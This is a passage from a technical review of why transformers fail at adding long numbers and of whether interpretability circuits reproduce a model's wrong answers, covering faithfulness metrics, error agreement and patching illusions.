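In both published examples of the model's wrong answers, it dropped one digit from each number and added the rest correctly. For 90894030287 + 67924160281, it skipped the 8 in the tens place of the first number and the 2 in the hundreds place of the second, so it added ten columns instead of eleven. Its answer, 15881819108, is exactly the sum of the two shortened numbers. Two examples are too few to show how common this error is, but the model could clearly still add and carry.

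Shen and colleagues then made fixed positions less useful by putting random spaces between characters. Accuracy rose to 99% at 11 digits but was 9% at 12. In another version, the model copied out at every step the digits it still had to add, so the next pair was always at the front. This raised accuracy to 96% at 12 digits and 55% at 13. In the published 13-digit failure, every column sum was right, but the model lost two digits while copying its running answer.

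Accuracy may fall on longer sums because they reach positions in the text whose encodings the model never learned. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* by shifting training problems to random positions in a long text, so that training covered every position. On plain addition, their models still did no better than chance on problems at least five tokens longer than those in training. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) had already found that random shifts helped on other tasks but didn't fully solve the problem of longer inputs.

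Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs if a short program in RASP-L can solve the task at every length. RASP-L is a restricted programming language whose operations match what transformer layers can easily do. A RASP-L program can move to the next place in a text but can't do calculations such as finding the middle of the prompt, which plain addition requires. Marking each digit with a letter for its column removes the need for these calculations. For example, 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7, and the answer, written with the ones digit first, is b1a9. With these letters, models could add random numbers longer than those in training, as the researchers predicted.

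Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined column letters and right-to-left answers with a relative encoding called FIRE, which learns how attention should depend on distance. They also randomized the position numbers during training. The best of ten models trained on numbers of up to 40 digits got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Models trained on up to 30 digits could add numbers of up to 45 digits, those trained on up to 20 could add up to 25, and those trained on up to 10 could not add longer numbers, even though the shorter ranges had more training examples.

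Without letters, models trained on ten digits often summed digits next to the ones they should have summed when they tried eleven-digit sums. Putting each pair of matching digits side by side in the prompt didn't help, because the errors moved to neighbouring digits of the answer. With encodings other than FIRE, models also lost track of where the sum started or ended and stopped early. The worked example predicted an early stop for absolute positions, but these models used relative encodings or none, so models must also be able to lose track of where a sum ends in other ways.

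McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, built the markers into the model. Their Abacus embeddings add the same code to every digit in a column. Numbers are written in reverse, so the count of columns starts from the units. In training, the count begins at a random value from 1 to 100, so a model trained on numbers of at most 20 digits still learns codes up to about 120.

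With a standard architecture, these models got 92.9% of sums right on numbers beyond the training range and up to 100 digits long. Reusing the same layers several times and feeding the input into each layer again raised this to 99.1%. The paper reports successful addition of numbers with up to 120 digits, which is about where the trained codes run out. This limit follows from the design, and a wider range of starting values should raise it.

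| Study | Digits in training | How the model finds digits | Accuracy on longer sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 2–10 | standard positions | 0% at 11 digits |
| Shen and colleagues | 2–10 | random spaces | 99% at 11, 9% at 12 |
| Shen and colleagues | 2–10 | remaining digits copied at each step | 96% at 12, 55% at 13 |
| Zhou, Alon and colleagues | 1–40 | column letters and FIRE | over 98% at 100 (best of ten models) |
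| McLeish and colleagues | 1–20 | Abacus embeddings | up to 99% at 100 |

### A hundreds digit that works as a carry

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, studied the step from two digits to three in very small models. He trained them on all 10,000 sums of two two-digit numbers, which include all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. A model with absolute positions got 92% of these sums right. Adding a leading zero to each number, so that 49 + 07 became 049 + 007, reduced its accuracy to 0.08%. The arithmetic was the same, so the change of layout must have caused the drop.

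Adding the longer layout to the training data raised accuracy on these rewritten sums to 44%, but the models still failed on almost all real three-digit sums. In the two-digit training sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1 because it is only the carry from the tens. A model that still writes only this carry in the hundreds place should answer 241 + 320 with 061 instead of 561. This is the same mistake as the 083978 predicted above for a model with too few markers.

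Shintani checked the model's logits for the hundreds digit on three sets of sums. The digit that would fit a carry scored higher than the correct digit, by 99 to 288 points on average. After he added training examples that contradicted the carry interpretation, the correct digit scored higher on all three sets. The same amount of extra training without these examples didn't have this effect.

Even then, the models got fewer than 5% of three-digit sums completely right, because they often combined correct upper digits with wrong lower ones. Training on examples that taught the two parts together eventually raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, depending on the carries. These models have one layer and are far smaller than any commercial model, but they show that fixing one cause of failure can expose another.

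### Telling three causes apart

Accuracy can fall as numbers get longer because the model misaligns the digits, because it can't follow a carry across enough columns, or because small independent errors add up. Each cause would produce a different curve of accuracy against length and different mistakes.

| Cause | Accuracy as random numbers get longer | Accuracy on long cascading carries | Typical mistake |
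|---|---|---|---|
| Lost alignment | high up to the training length, then a collapse | same as for other sums | missing digits, a shifted sum or an early stop |
| Narrow carry window | slow decline | collapse once the cascade is longer than the window | a lost or extra carry beside columns that add to 9 |
| Independent errors | slow decline from the start | similar to other sums of the same length | single wrong digits anywhere in the answer |

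The fall in accuracy in Shen and colleagues' experiment, from 100% to 0% with one extra digit, is consistent with the model losing digit alignment, and so are the dropped digits.

A narrow carry window is much harder to recognise from a curve of accuracy against number length. If the one-layer circuit described earlier kept its alignment on longer numbers, it would get about 80% of random 50-digit sums and 64% of 100-digit sums right. Independent errors at a suitable rate would give almost the same figures. Researchers can distinguish the two causes only by choosing sums with long carry cascades.

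Zhou, Bradley and colleagues ran this test with sums such as 381 + 619 = 1000, in which a carry passes through every column. They gave models column letters, which largely solves the alignment problem, and tested them on 50-digit sums. Most runs were perfect when models wrote the answer from the right and training included numbers of more than 40 digits, but models that wrote from the left failed to generalise at all, although they had handled longer random sums. The difference is strong evidence that the carry window was too narrow, because a model that writes from the right needs only the carry from the digit it has just written.

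The window depends at least partly on the training data. Models trained on cascades of every length in equal proportions could add longer numbers from the left, even on the hardest sums. Extra cascades hadn't helped the one-layer addition models described earlier, which suggests that a model also needs enough layers to use such examples.

The best models of Zhou, Alon and colleagues seem to fail for the third reason. At 100 digits, their errors were spread fairly evenly across the answer and were about equally common with and without carries. Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit. The researchers concluded that carrying isn't a major obstacle to adding longer numbers, but their models wrote answers from right to left and their test sums were random, so the carries were easy. When models with FIRE wrote from left to right,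 accuracy declined beyond 60 digits, and the researchers suspected that carries were the cause.

Frontier models probably fail for more than one of these reasons, since Bie and colleagues found many misalignments as well as close carry errors.

### Errors that build up together

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue that the formula that assumes independent errors fits long tasks poorly. They propose that attention is slightly inaccurate for every token, and that these inaccuracies add up until they push the model towards a wrong token. Because the same few digits recur, the inaccuracies can point in the same direction, so their sum can grow in proportion to length.

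Their formula has two adjustable quantities. One is a noise rate, r, and the other, q, is roughly the number of directions in which the model could go wrong. If q is 2, accuracy at length c simplifies to:

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this with the independent-error formula, with both set to give 50% at 50 digits. These are illustrative figures, not measurements.

| Digits | Independent errors | Errors that build up together |
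|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 100% |
| 25 | 71% | 94% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 25% | 16% |

When errors build up together, accuracy plateaus and then falls steeply. The fall depends on the total amount of noise, so it isn't tied to the length of the longest number in training, but it could look like lost alignment if only a few lengths were tested.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning switched on. They used eight tasks, including arithmetic, and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted well in most cases, but it deviated systematically in some and failed completely in one. They fitted r and q to the measured accuracies, so most of this evidence concerns how often models fail.

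It also gives little information about the cause inside the model. Raju and Netrapalli didn't examine attention directly, and a version of the formula with uncorrelated inaccuracies fitted about as well. Bie and colleagues obtained their fit with independent errors, but they asked for only the answer and counted only failures at close carries, so the two sets of results needn't conflict.

### Has anyone predicted the breakdown from a circuit?

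No published study appears to have traced a circuit in an addition model, used it to predict how the model would fail on longer numbers, and then tested the prediction. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) states that it is still unclear which mechanisms cause length generalization to differ between tasks.

The successful predictions in this area came from evidence other than identified internal mechanisms. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used how short a program for the task could be to predict which changes to the task would help, and they explicitly didn't claim that models learn the same program. The 120-digit limit of Abacus embeddings comes from the range of codes used in training. For addition, Shintani's measurements of logits and attention come closest to identifying a mechanism, but he didn't reconstruct a full circuit.

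Predicting the breakdown from a model's design alone would be difficult. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights. All ten were perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. Size was not a reliable guide either, since a model with 5 million parameters reached 80% accuracy at 100 digits and did better than one with 268 million. The difference between the successful runs and the others must be in the weights, where a traced circuit could in principle reveal it.

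Some recent work does examine model internals on longer inputs. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) ablated attention heads one at a time to compare how models add and subtract, then examined whether models that use similar heads for two tasks also generalise to similar lengths on both. Comparing heads in this way could help predict whether the ability to handle longer inputs transfers between tasks, but not which wrong answer a model will give. In speech recognition, *Aligner-Encoders* (2025) includes an attention map for a recording 1.5 times longer than any in training. The model aligned only part of the speech, which explains why its transcripts sometimes left out later words.

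*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) identifies a specific component that fails, though in a model that tracks depth in a sequence instead of adding. On lengths of 50 to 60, the model's accuracy was about 95% when it was trained on lengths of 2 to 48, compared with 99.99% when training covered the longer lengths. The paper traces the errors to neurons in the first layer's MLP that depend on absolute position, so unseen positions fall between the values the neurons learned. It offers this to explain the drop and does not present it as a forecast.

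*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) calculates a score to predict whether the positional part of a single attention head, fitted at a short length, will still work at a longer one. Models with a score near 1 usually succeed at the longer length. A low score doesn't reliably predict failure, because a model can also find tokens by their content or combine several heads. Some models succeeded with a score of 0.

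## Testing whether a circuit repeats the model's wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits account for a model's errors on several tasks, including subtraction. They ran each circuit with the rest of the model ablated and compared its answers with the full model's. Many of the circuits repeated the model's right answers much more reliably than its wrong ones.

### What the usual score leaves out

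Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, define it as:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The metric m is the difference between the logit of the right answer and the logit of the right answer to a second problem. Activity from that second problem replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit separates the two answers as strongly as the full model does.

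Suppose the problem is 64 − 27 = 37 and the replacement activity comes from 71 − 19 = 52. The score compares the logits of 37 and 52. If the model fails to borrow and writes 47, the score doesn't include the logit of 47.

Even in a task with only two possible answers, a circuit can closely match the model's average logit difference without repeating any of its mistakes. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by 4 logits on 944 prompts and the wrong answer by half a logit on 56, for an average of about 3.75. A circuit that prefers the right answer by half a logit on those 56 prompts, and matches the model on the rest, would average 3.80. If the fully ablated model averages 0, the circuit's faithfulness is about 1.01, almost a perfect score of 1, although the circuit repeats none of the model's errors.

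### Correct agreement and error agreement

Zhang and colleagues start from a fixed list of candidate answers, such as the numbers from 0 to 99. The candidate with the highest logit counts as the answer, both for the model and for the circuit. They then divide the prompts by whether the full model is right and calculate two rates:

- correct agreement = (prompts where the model is right and the circuit gives the same answer) / (prompts where the model is right)
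- error agreement = (prompts where the model is wrong and the circuit gives the same wrong answer) / (prompts where the model is wrong)

The table shows the calculation for seven invented results.

| Problem | Right answer | Model | Circuit | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 − 27 | 37 | 37 | 37 | yes |
| 85 − 31 | 54 | 54 | 54 | yes |
| 90 − 46 | 44 | 44 | 44 | yes |
| 72 − 58 | 14 | 14 | 24 | no |
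| 53 − 19 | 34 | 44 | 44 | yes |
| 81 − 36 | 45 | 55 | 45 | no |
| 60 − 24 | 36 | 46 | 26 | no |

The model is right on the first four problems, and the circuit matches it on three of them, so correct agreement is 75%. The circuit matches one of the model's three mistakes, so error agreement is 33%. The model and the circuit each get four problems right, so they have the same accuracy even though they share only one mistake.

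In the last two rows, the circuit fails to repeat the model's wrong answer in different ways. It gives the right answer for 81 − 36 and a different wrong answer for 60 − 24. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies count these two kinds of failure separately.

### The main result, on names

The clearest results come from GPT-2 small on a task about names. One prompt reads, "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is Sara, and the only other candidate is Courtney. The model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts.

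Zhang and colleagues tested a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads, which other researchers had worked out by hand, and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time when doing so hardly changes the model's output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The target for all three was the model's full output, including its output on prompts it got wrong. Each cell in the table gives correct agreement first and error agreement second.

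| Circuit | Mean activity outside the circuit | Activity from another prompt | Learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 26 heads | 99.5% / 15.2% | 91.2% / 40.6% | 100% / 10.0% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3% / 11.8% | 91.5% / 24.8% | 99.7% / 8.1% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1% / 41.7% | 97.8% / 51.4% | 99.8% / 44.0% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 98.3% / 11.4% | 93.7% / 17.6% | 99.2% / 15.2% |

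When activity outside each circuit was set to its mean, the four circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Where the model gave the wrong name, the circuits usually gave the right one, so they matched fewer errors than the half expected from choosing between the two names at random.

By these figures, the hand-made circuit gets about 99.4% of prompts right, slightly more than GPT-2 small's 99.1%. The circuit describes a good way of doing the task, but the model doesn't always do it that way.

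Overall agreement would have hidden the problem, because the hand-made circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on about 98.8% of all prompts. A rule that always gave the right name would agree on 99.1% without repeating any of the model's errors.

### How the choice of ablation changes the result

Error agreement was higher for every circuit when the replacement activity came from another prompt instead of an average. For the hand-made circuit, it rose from 15.2% to 40.6%, but correct agreement fell by more than 8 points, so activity from other prompts seems to make this circuit generally less reliable. Since there are only two names, any mistake the circuit makes on a prompt the model got wrong matches the model's answer. Part of the increase could therefore come from extra mistakes that match the model's by chance.

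The ordinary faithfulness score is also sensitive to such choices. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the same circuit's score changed substantially when they computed a ratio for each prompt and averaged the ratios, instead of dividing one average by another. The score was also higher for one order of the names than for the other.

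A circuit does not always match the model's right answers more often than its errors. In a second task, a small four-layer model had to choose the next argument in a Python function's documentation from 14 candidates. It was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit for this task matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers. When the replacement activity came from another prompt, both rates were 66.3%.

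On the Python task, the EAP-IG circuit under mean ablation had the highest error agreement of any circuit tested but the lowest faithfulness score, 0.651. The hand-made circuit had a faithfulness score of 1.017 under mean ablation but matched only 35.8% of the model's errors. Choosing between the two by faithfulness would therefore favor the circuit that matches fewer of the model's errors.

A small gap can also result from poor agreement on correct answers. For the hand-made Python circuit, taking activity from another prompt reduced the gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

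### Larger circuits and more errors to learn from

A circuit that includes the whole model must match every answer, right or wrong, so both rates reach 100% at full size. The useful comparison is how quickly they rise as the circuit grows. On names, the EAP-IG circuit matched errors best but was also by far the largest. It keeps a fifth of GPT-2 small's connections, which number 32,491 according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). Size may not be the only reason it matched errors best, because the methods differ in other ways too.

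Zhang and colleagues varied circuit size more systematically, testing circuits with 0.1% to 100% of a model's connections on tasks from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma-2-2B's connections reproduced 80.3% of the full model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

A shortage of errors during the search can't fully explain that gap, since Gemma got 38.4% of the search questions wrong. On the name task, where errors are rare, the researchers gave errors half the total weight when ACDC searched for a circuit. Average error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because the model is right 99% of the time, the new circuit would match it less often overall. In 100,000 ordinary prompts, it would match about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer right answers.

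A search with 500 errors and 500 right answers did a little better, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

In a multiple-choice test of a circuit for Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed bias for each answer letter to the circuit's output. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 38.5% to 62.8% on questions the model got wrong, and from 59.3% to 70.3% on those it got right. But they fitted the bias to match the model's answers, so the improvement is little evidence that the circuit contains the cause of the errors.

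### Errors that are nearly ties

Models often make mistakes when two answers have almost the same logit. Removing most of a model changes all its logits a little, and a small change can reverse a near tie. A circuit might therefore repeat the model's errors less reliably than its right answers simply because the errors were closer to ties.

To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer whose margin, the difference between the two highest logits, was within 0.1 of the error's. If fragility explains the gap, the circuit should fail to repeat the paired right answers about as often as it fails to repeat the errors.

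On a difficult set of science questions, pairing reversed the gap between right and wrong answers. A circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B repeated 80.0% of all the model's right answers and 54.9% of its wrong ones, but only 46.7% of the paired right answers. On an easier set, Gemma's circuits still had gaps of 15 to 21 points after pairing at three of the sizes tested.

On names, the hand-made circuit under mean ablation matched 94.9% of the paired right answers and 14.8% of the errors. Fragility doesn't explain this difference, because disturbing near ties should also have turned many narrow right answers into wrong ones. The circuit's answers shifted almost entirely towards the right name, which suggests that the ablated parts of GPT-2 small had been pushing the model towards the wrong one.

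### Putting the missing parts back

The researchers then tried to find those parts. The hand-made circuit uses each head only at particular places in the prompt, such as the last word or the second mention of the repeated name. They listed 3,574 possible additions, each one head at one kind of position, and searched for a small set that would restore the errors. The search score rose with error agreement, fell slightly with each addition, and fell sharply if correct agreement dropped by more than half a percentage point.

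Zhang and colleagues fixed the choice of 63 additions before testing it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which GPT-2 small had got wrong.

| Circuit | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made circuit | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| With the 63 selected additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |
| With similar sets of random additions | 17.3% to 41.3% | not given |
| With a fixed bias towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.9% |

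Every error in this task consists of choosing the repeated name, so a circuit could match some errors merely by favouring that name on every prompt. The fixed bias does this, and when it was set to lose as many right answers as the 63 additions did, it matched only 20.4% of the errors. The additions therefore help the circuit fail on the same prompts as the model, well beyond the effect of making the wrong name more likely overall.

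Random additions also raised error agreement, to a median of 29.3%, so some of the improvement comes from having a larger circuit. However, none of the random sets came close to 75.1%.

The enlarged circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its right answers. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement with the model's correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the researchers had planned to allow. The circuit also grew from 26 heads at particular positions to 89. Reproducing most of the mistakes therefore took 63 additions, more than twice the size of the original circuit that explained the model's correct answers.

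### Why the model picks the wrong name

Zhang and colleagues traced how the additions produce the 137 newly matched errors. In the original circuit, some heads copy a name into the answer, while others steer them away from the name that appears twice. The added heads bring in information about the object, such as the bone in the example. This weakens the effect of the steering heads, so the copying heads copy Courtney instead of Sara.

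To test the object's role, the researchers replaced the information from the object's position with information from a version of the prompt that said "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated the swap but held the output of the steering heads fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence therefore passes through the steering heads.

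A second cause is that five added heads in the first layer alter the encoding of the right name, making it harder for the copying heads to retrieve. Patching in this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) reported that the hand-made circuit differed most from the model when the object was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. The object shouldn't affect who receives it, so someone describing how to do the task correctly would have no reason to mention the object. An arithmetic circuit could miss errors for the same reason if something irrelevant to the sum, such as the wording of the question, sometimes influences the model's answer.

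### The arithmetic test is too small

Zhang and colleagues measured error agreement on only one arithmetic task, subtraction. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on problems with numbers of at most two digits and non-negative answers, phrased in six ways. They left out Gemma and Qwen because those models write some answers as several tokens, and a list of single-token candidates can't include those answers.

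The subtraction circuits did very well on the usual measures. One of these is the distance between a circuit's preference for the right answer and the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes. The subtraction circuits scored 0.0036, where 0 is perfect. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends this measure for explaining a model's full algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. But it is based on the faithfulness score, which doesn't take into account the wrong number the model wrote.

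Llama-3.1-8B got 944 of the 1,000 test problems right, leaving 56 errors. Zhang and colleagues plot agreement for subtraction as curves and don't discuss its values. With so few errors, any value on the error curve would be imprecise. If a circuit matches a share p of n independent errors, the 95% margin of uncertainty is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 56, the margin of error is 0.131, or about 13 percentage points either way. A circuit that matched half the errors in the test could have a true error agreement from 37% to 63%. The table gives the margins for the other tests, calculated with the same formula.

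| Test | Model errors | Uncertainty at 50% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Python arguments | 3,536 | ±1.6 points |
| Names, main test | 884 | ±3.3 points |
| Names, test of the repair | 225 | ±6.5 points |
| Subtraction | 56 | ±13 points |
| Subtraction, after margin matching | 20 | ±22 points |
| Addition | 7 | ±37 points |

Zhang and colleagues left addition out because it had only seven errors. Subtraction has 56, enough to reveal a gap as large as the one for names. If a circuit matched only 15% of them, the margin of error would be about 9 points, and the rate would still be far below a near-100% agreement on correct answers. But 56 errors are too few to tell whether one circuit is 10 points better than another.

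The errors are also too few to separate the explanations. Near ties can account for an entire gap, as they did on the science questions, and controlling for them leaves only 20 subtraction errors. Dividing those by type, for example into missed borrows and other mistakes, would leave even smaller groups. So there is no good estimate yet of how well an arithmetic circuit in a pretrained model repeats that model's mistakes.

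### Where more errors could come from

The shortage comes partly from how the benchmark divides its problems. Llama-3.1-8B made 849 errors on the 17,424 subtraction problems used to find the circuits. Moving 8,000 of those problems to the test set would add about 390 errors and reduce the uncertainty to less than 5 points. The corresponding addition set has 34,400 problems and should contain about 240 errors if the model fails as often there as in the test. The errors might not all be independent, though, because the same two numbers can appear in several problems with different wording.

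Restricting the answers to a list also removes some mistakes. Mueller and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B got 88% of the subtractions and 96% of the additions right when it could write anything. That is about 120 subtraction errors and 40 addition errors per 1,000 problems, compared with 56 and 7 when the answers were restricted. Some of the extra errors may be replies that aren't numbers, which would be of little use for studying borrowing or carrying.

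A different prompt can produce far more errors. In *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025), the same model got only 51.8% of subtractions right when given bare expressions with numbers from 0 to 100, so a thousand such problems would provide about 480 errors. The model does much better on the benchmark's prompts, so many of these errors probably have more to do with the format than with subtraction itself.

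In their study of wrong plus and minus signs, Agarwal and colleagues kept generating problems until each model had made enough mistakes. For determinants, Qwen-2.5-72B needed 675 problems to yield 206 sign errors, while the more accurate Gemma-3-27B needed 4,050 to yield 218. Collecting errors this way takes more problems as models improve, but arithmetic problems are easy to generate and a program can check the answers.

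### Other tests of arithmetic circuits

No other study seems to have measured how often an arithmetic circuit in a pretrained model repeats the model's wrong answers, and the heuristics circuit in Llama3-8B has not been tested this way. Several studies used scores that could not have detected a circuit's failure to repeat those answers.

Mamidanna and colleagues proposed that Llama models do mental arithmetic almost entirely at the last token, after the middle layers briefly transfer information to it from the numbers. They defined faithfulness as the reduced model's accuracy on problems that the full model gets right. Faithfulness for subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B was 88.9%, but this measure excludes the 48% of problems that the full model got wrong.

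Naganna and colleagues divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit of any token, then measured how much of this ratio their circuit preserved. When a model is wrong, the ratio indicates how close the right answer's logit was to the highest, but not which wrong answer the model gave. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, scored circuits for expressions such as 2 × 1 + 3 by an average logit difference, which has the same limitation as the benchmark's score.

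Two related studies don't test whether a circuit repeats the model's wrong answers. *The Validation Gap* (2025) looks for circuits that detect mistakes in text given to the model, such as "5 + 8 = 16", rather than mistakes the model makes. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on three-digit addition that classified the model's answers as right or wrong with over 90% accuracy. Probes could also recover both the correct sum and the model's answer from its internal activity, even when the two differed. If the correct sum is available inside a model that writes a wrong one, a circuit could easily keep the part that adds and leave out whatever overrides it, much as the hand-made circuit does with names.

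GPT-J would be a good model for a larger test. Mamidanna and colleagues found that it got only 55.9% of additions right, so 1,000 sums would give about 440 errors, enough to estimate the share a circuit reproduces with an uncertainty of less than 5 percentage points. GPT-J also writes small sums as single tokens. But nearly half of its wrong numerical answers in Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiment were exactly ten too low, so a proposed circuit would have to predict the wrong answers clearly better than subtracting ten from the right answer does.

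## What a successful error prediction proves and what can imitate it

Even if a circuit reproduced most of GPT-J's wrong sums in a larger test, it could still be a poor account of how GPT-J adds. Explanations can pass the usual tests and be wrong, and simple methods can predict errors without explaining them.

### A patch that works through an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can change a model's answer in the expected way by opening a route that the model doesn't normally use. A successful patch therefore doesn't prove that the patched part normally causes the answer, which is what patching is meant to show.

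Their simplest example is a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives. It computes three hidden values, multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results.

| | First value (× 0) | Second value (× 2) | Third value (× 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 after the patch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Normally, only the third value affects the output. The first value is disconnected, because the network multiplies it by 0. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. The patch takes the sum of the first two values from the run on 5 and imposes it on the run on 1, raising both values by the same amount. The difference in the disconnected value between the two runs therefore makes the dormant value nonzero, which changes the output to 5. An experimenter might wrongly conclude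 from this change that the network stores its input in the first two values.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the task about names. To choose the right name, the model uses whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched for a single direction in the model's activity that conveys this, once in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing, and once in the residual stream.

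| What the experimenters patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

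A fall of more than 100% means that, on average, the model scores the wrong name higher than the right one. The residual-stream direction behaves like a pathway the model really uses, since it still works without its disconnected part. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test used new names, objects and sentence templates. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one reveals little about what the MLP has learned.

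Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine route fail too. In the tiny network, raising the third value by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the direction of the third value also has a disconnected part. When Wu and colleagues removed it, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5 and had a fifth of its original effect.

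That result depends on how they did the calculation. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and they patched with the shortened version, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a patch for a direction of length 1. Restoring the length makes the output 5 again, so the genuine direction passes the test. The misleading direction then passes too, because the two are identical once their disconnected parts are removed and their length is restored. Without rescaling, the genuine direction keeps 20% of its effect and the misleading one keeps 40%. Neither paper makes this comparison, but it shows that the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network.

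Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues found similar results in GPT-2 but interpret them differently. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also changed about 4% of answers through the MLP and about 70% through the residual stream. Both groups therefore think that the MLP conveys little about the order of the names. Wu and colleagues consider the 4% result a failed search rather than a misleading discovery. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the model's preference by half is worth noticing even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

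They also found directions that could make GPT-2 XL output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger here, because each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the second fact's answer, so it needn't show where the model stores facts.

Error prediction would detect a dormant route only some of the time. If a model really sends its carries along a direction, missed carries should occur when activity along it is too low. A dormant route shouldn't show this pattern, but its disconnected part might, because that part varies with the input. Repairing errors can be even more misleading, because patching the correct carry through a dormant route could fix wrong sums just as well as patching it through the real one.

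### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

Every explanation of a model omits some details, and those details may matter only on unusual inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained to match brackets. The brackets came in 20 kinds and were nested up to ten deep, and the models had to choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten places back.

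The researchers simplified the second layer's attention by keeping only the directions in which its activity varied most across 1,000 training sequences. With four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Even with eight directions, the simplified model failed on some unfamiliar cases that the original solved.

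A different simplification made the model attend only to the token with the highest attention score. This version matched the original on new patterns, but on deeper nesting the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better. It therefore missed some of the original's failures, whereas the other simplification predicted failures that didn't happen.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they took larger models trained to predict the next character in Java code and tested them on more deeply nested Java and on other programming languages. They suggest that the gaps are larger for tasks that require using one particular piece of information precisely, and smaller where many local clues help. Carrying requires that kind of precision, so a carry circuit mapped on short sums may well give wrong predictions for long ones.

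An explanation of how a model handles familiar inputs needn't cover unfamiliar ones if the researchers state the range in advance, but that restriction can leave few errors to predict. The bracket models reached perfect accuracy on familiar patterns, so they made no errors there to test an explanation against. Comparing errors on new patterns and deeper nesting would expose both simplifications.

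### Several circuits for one network

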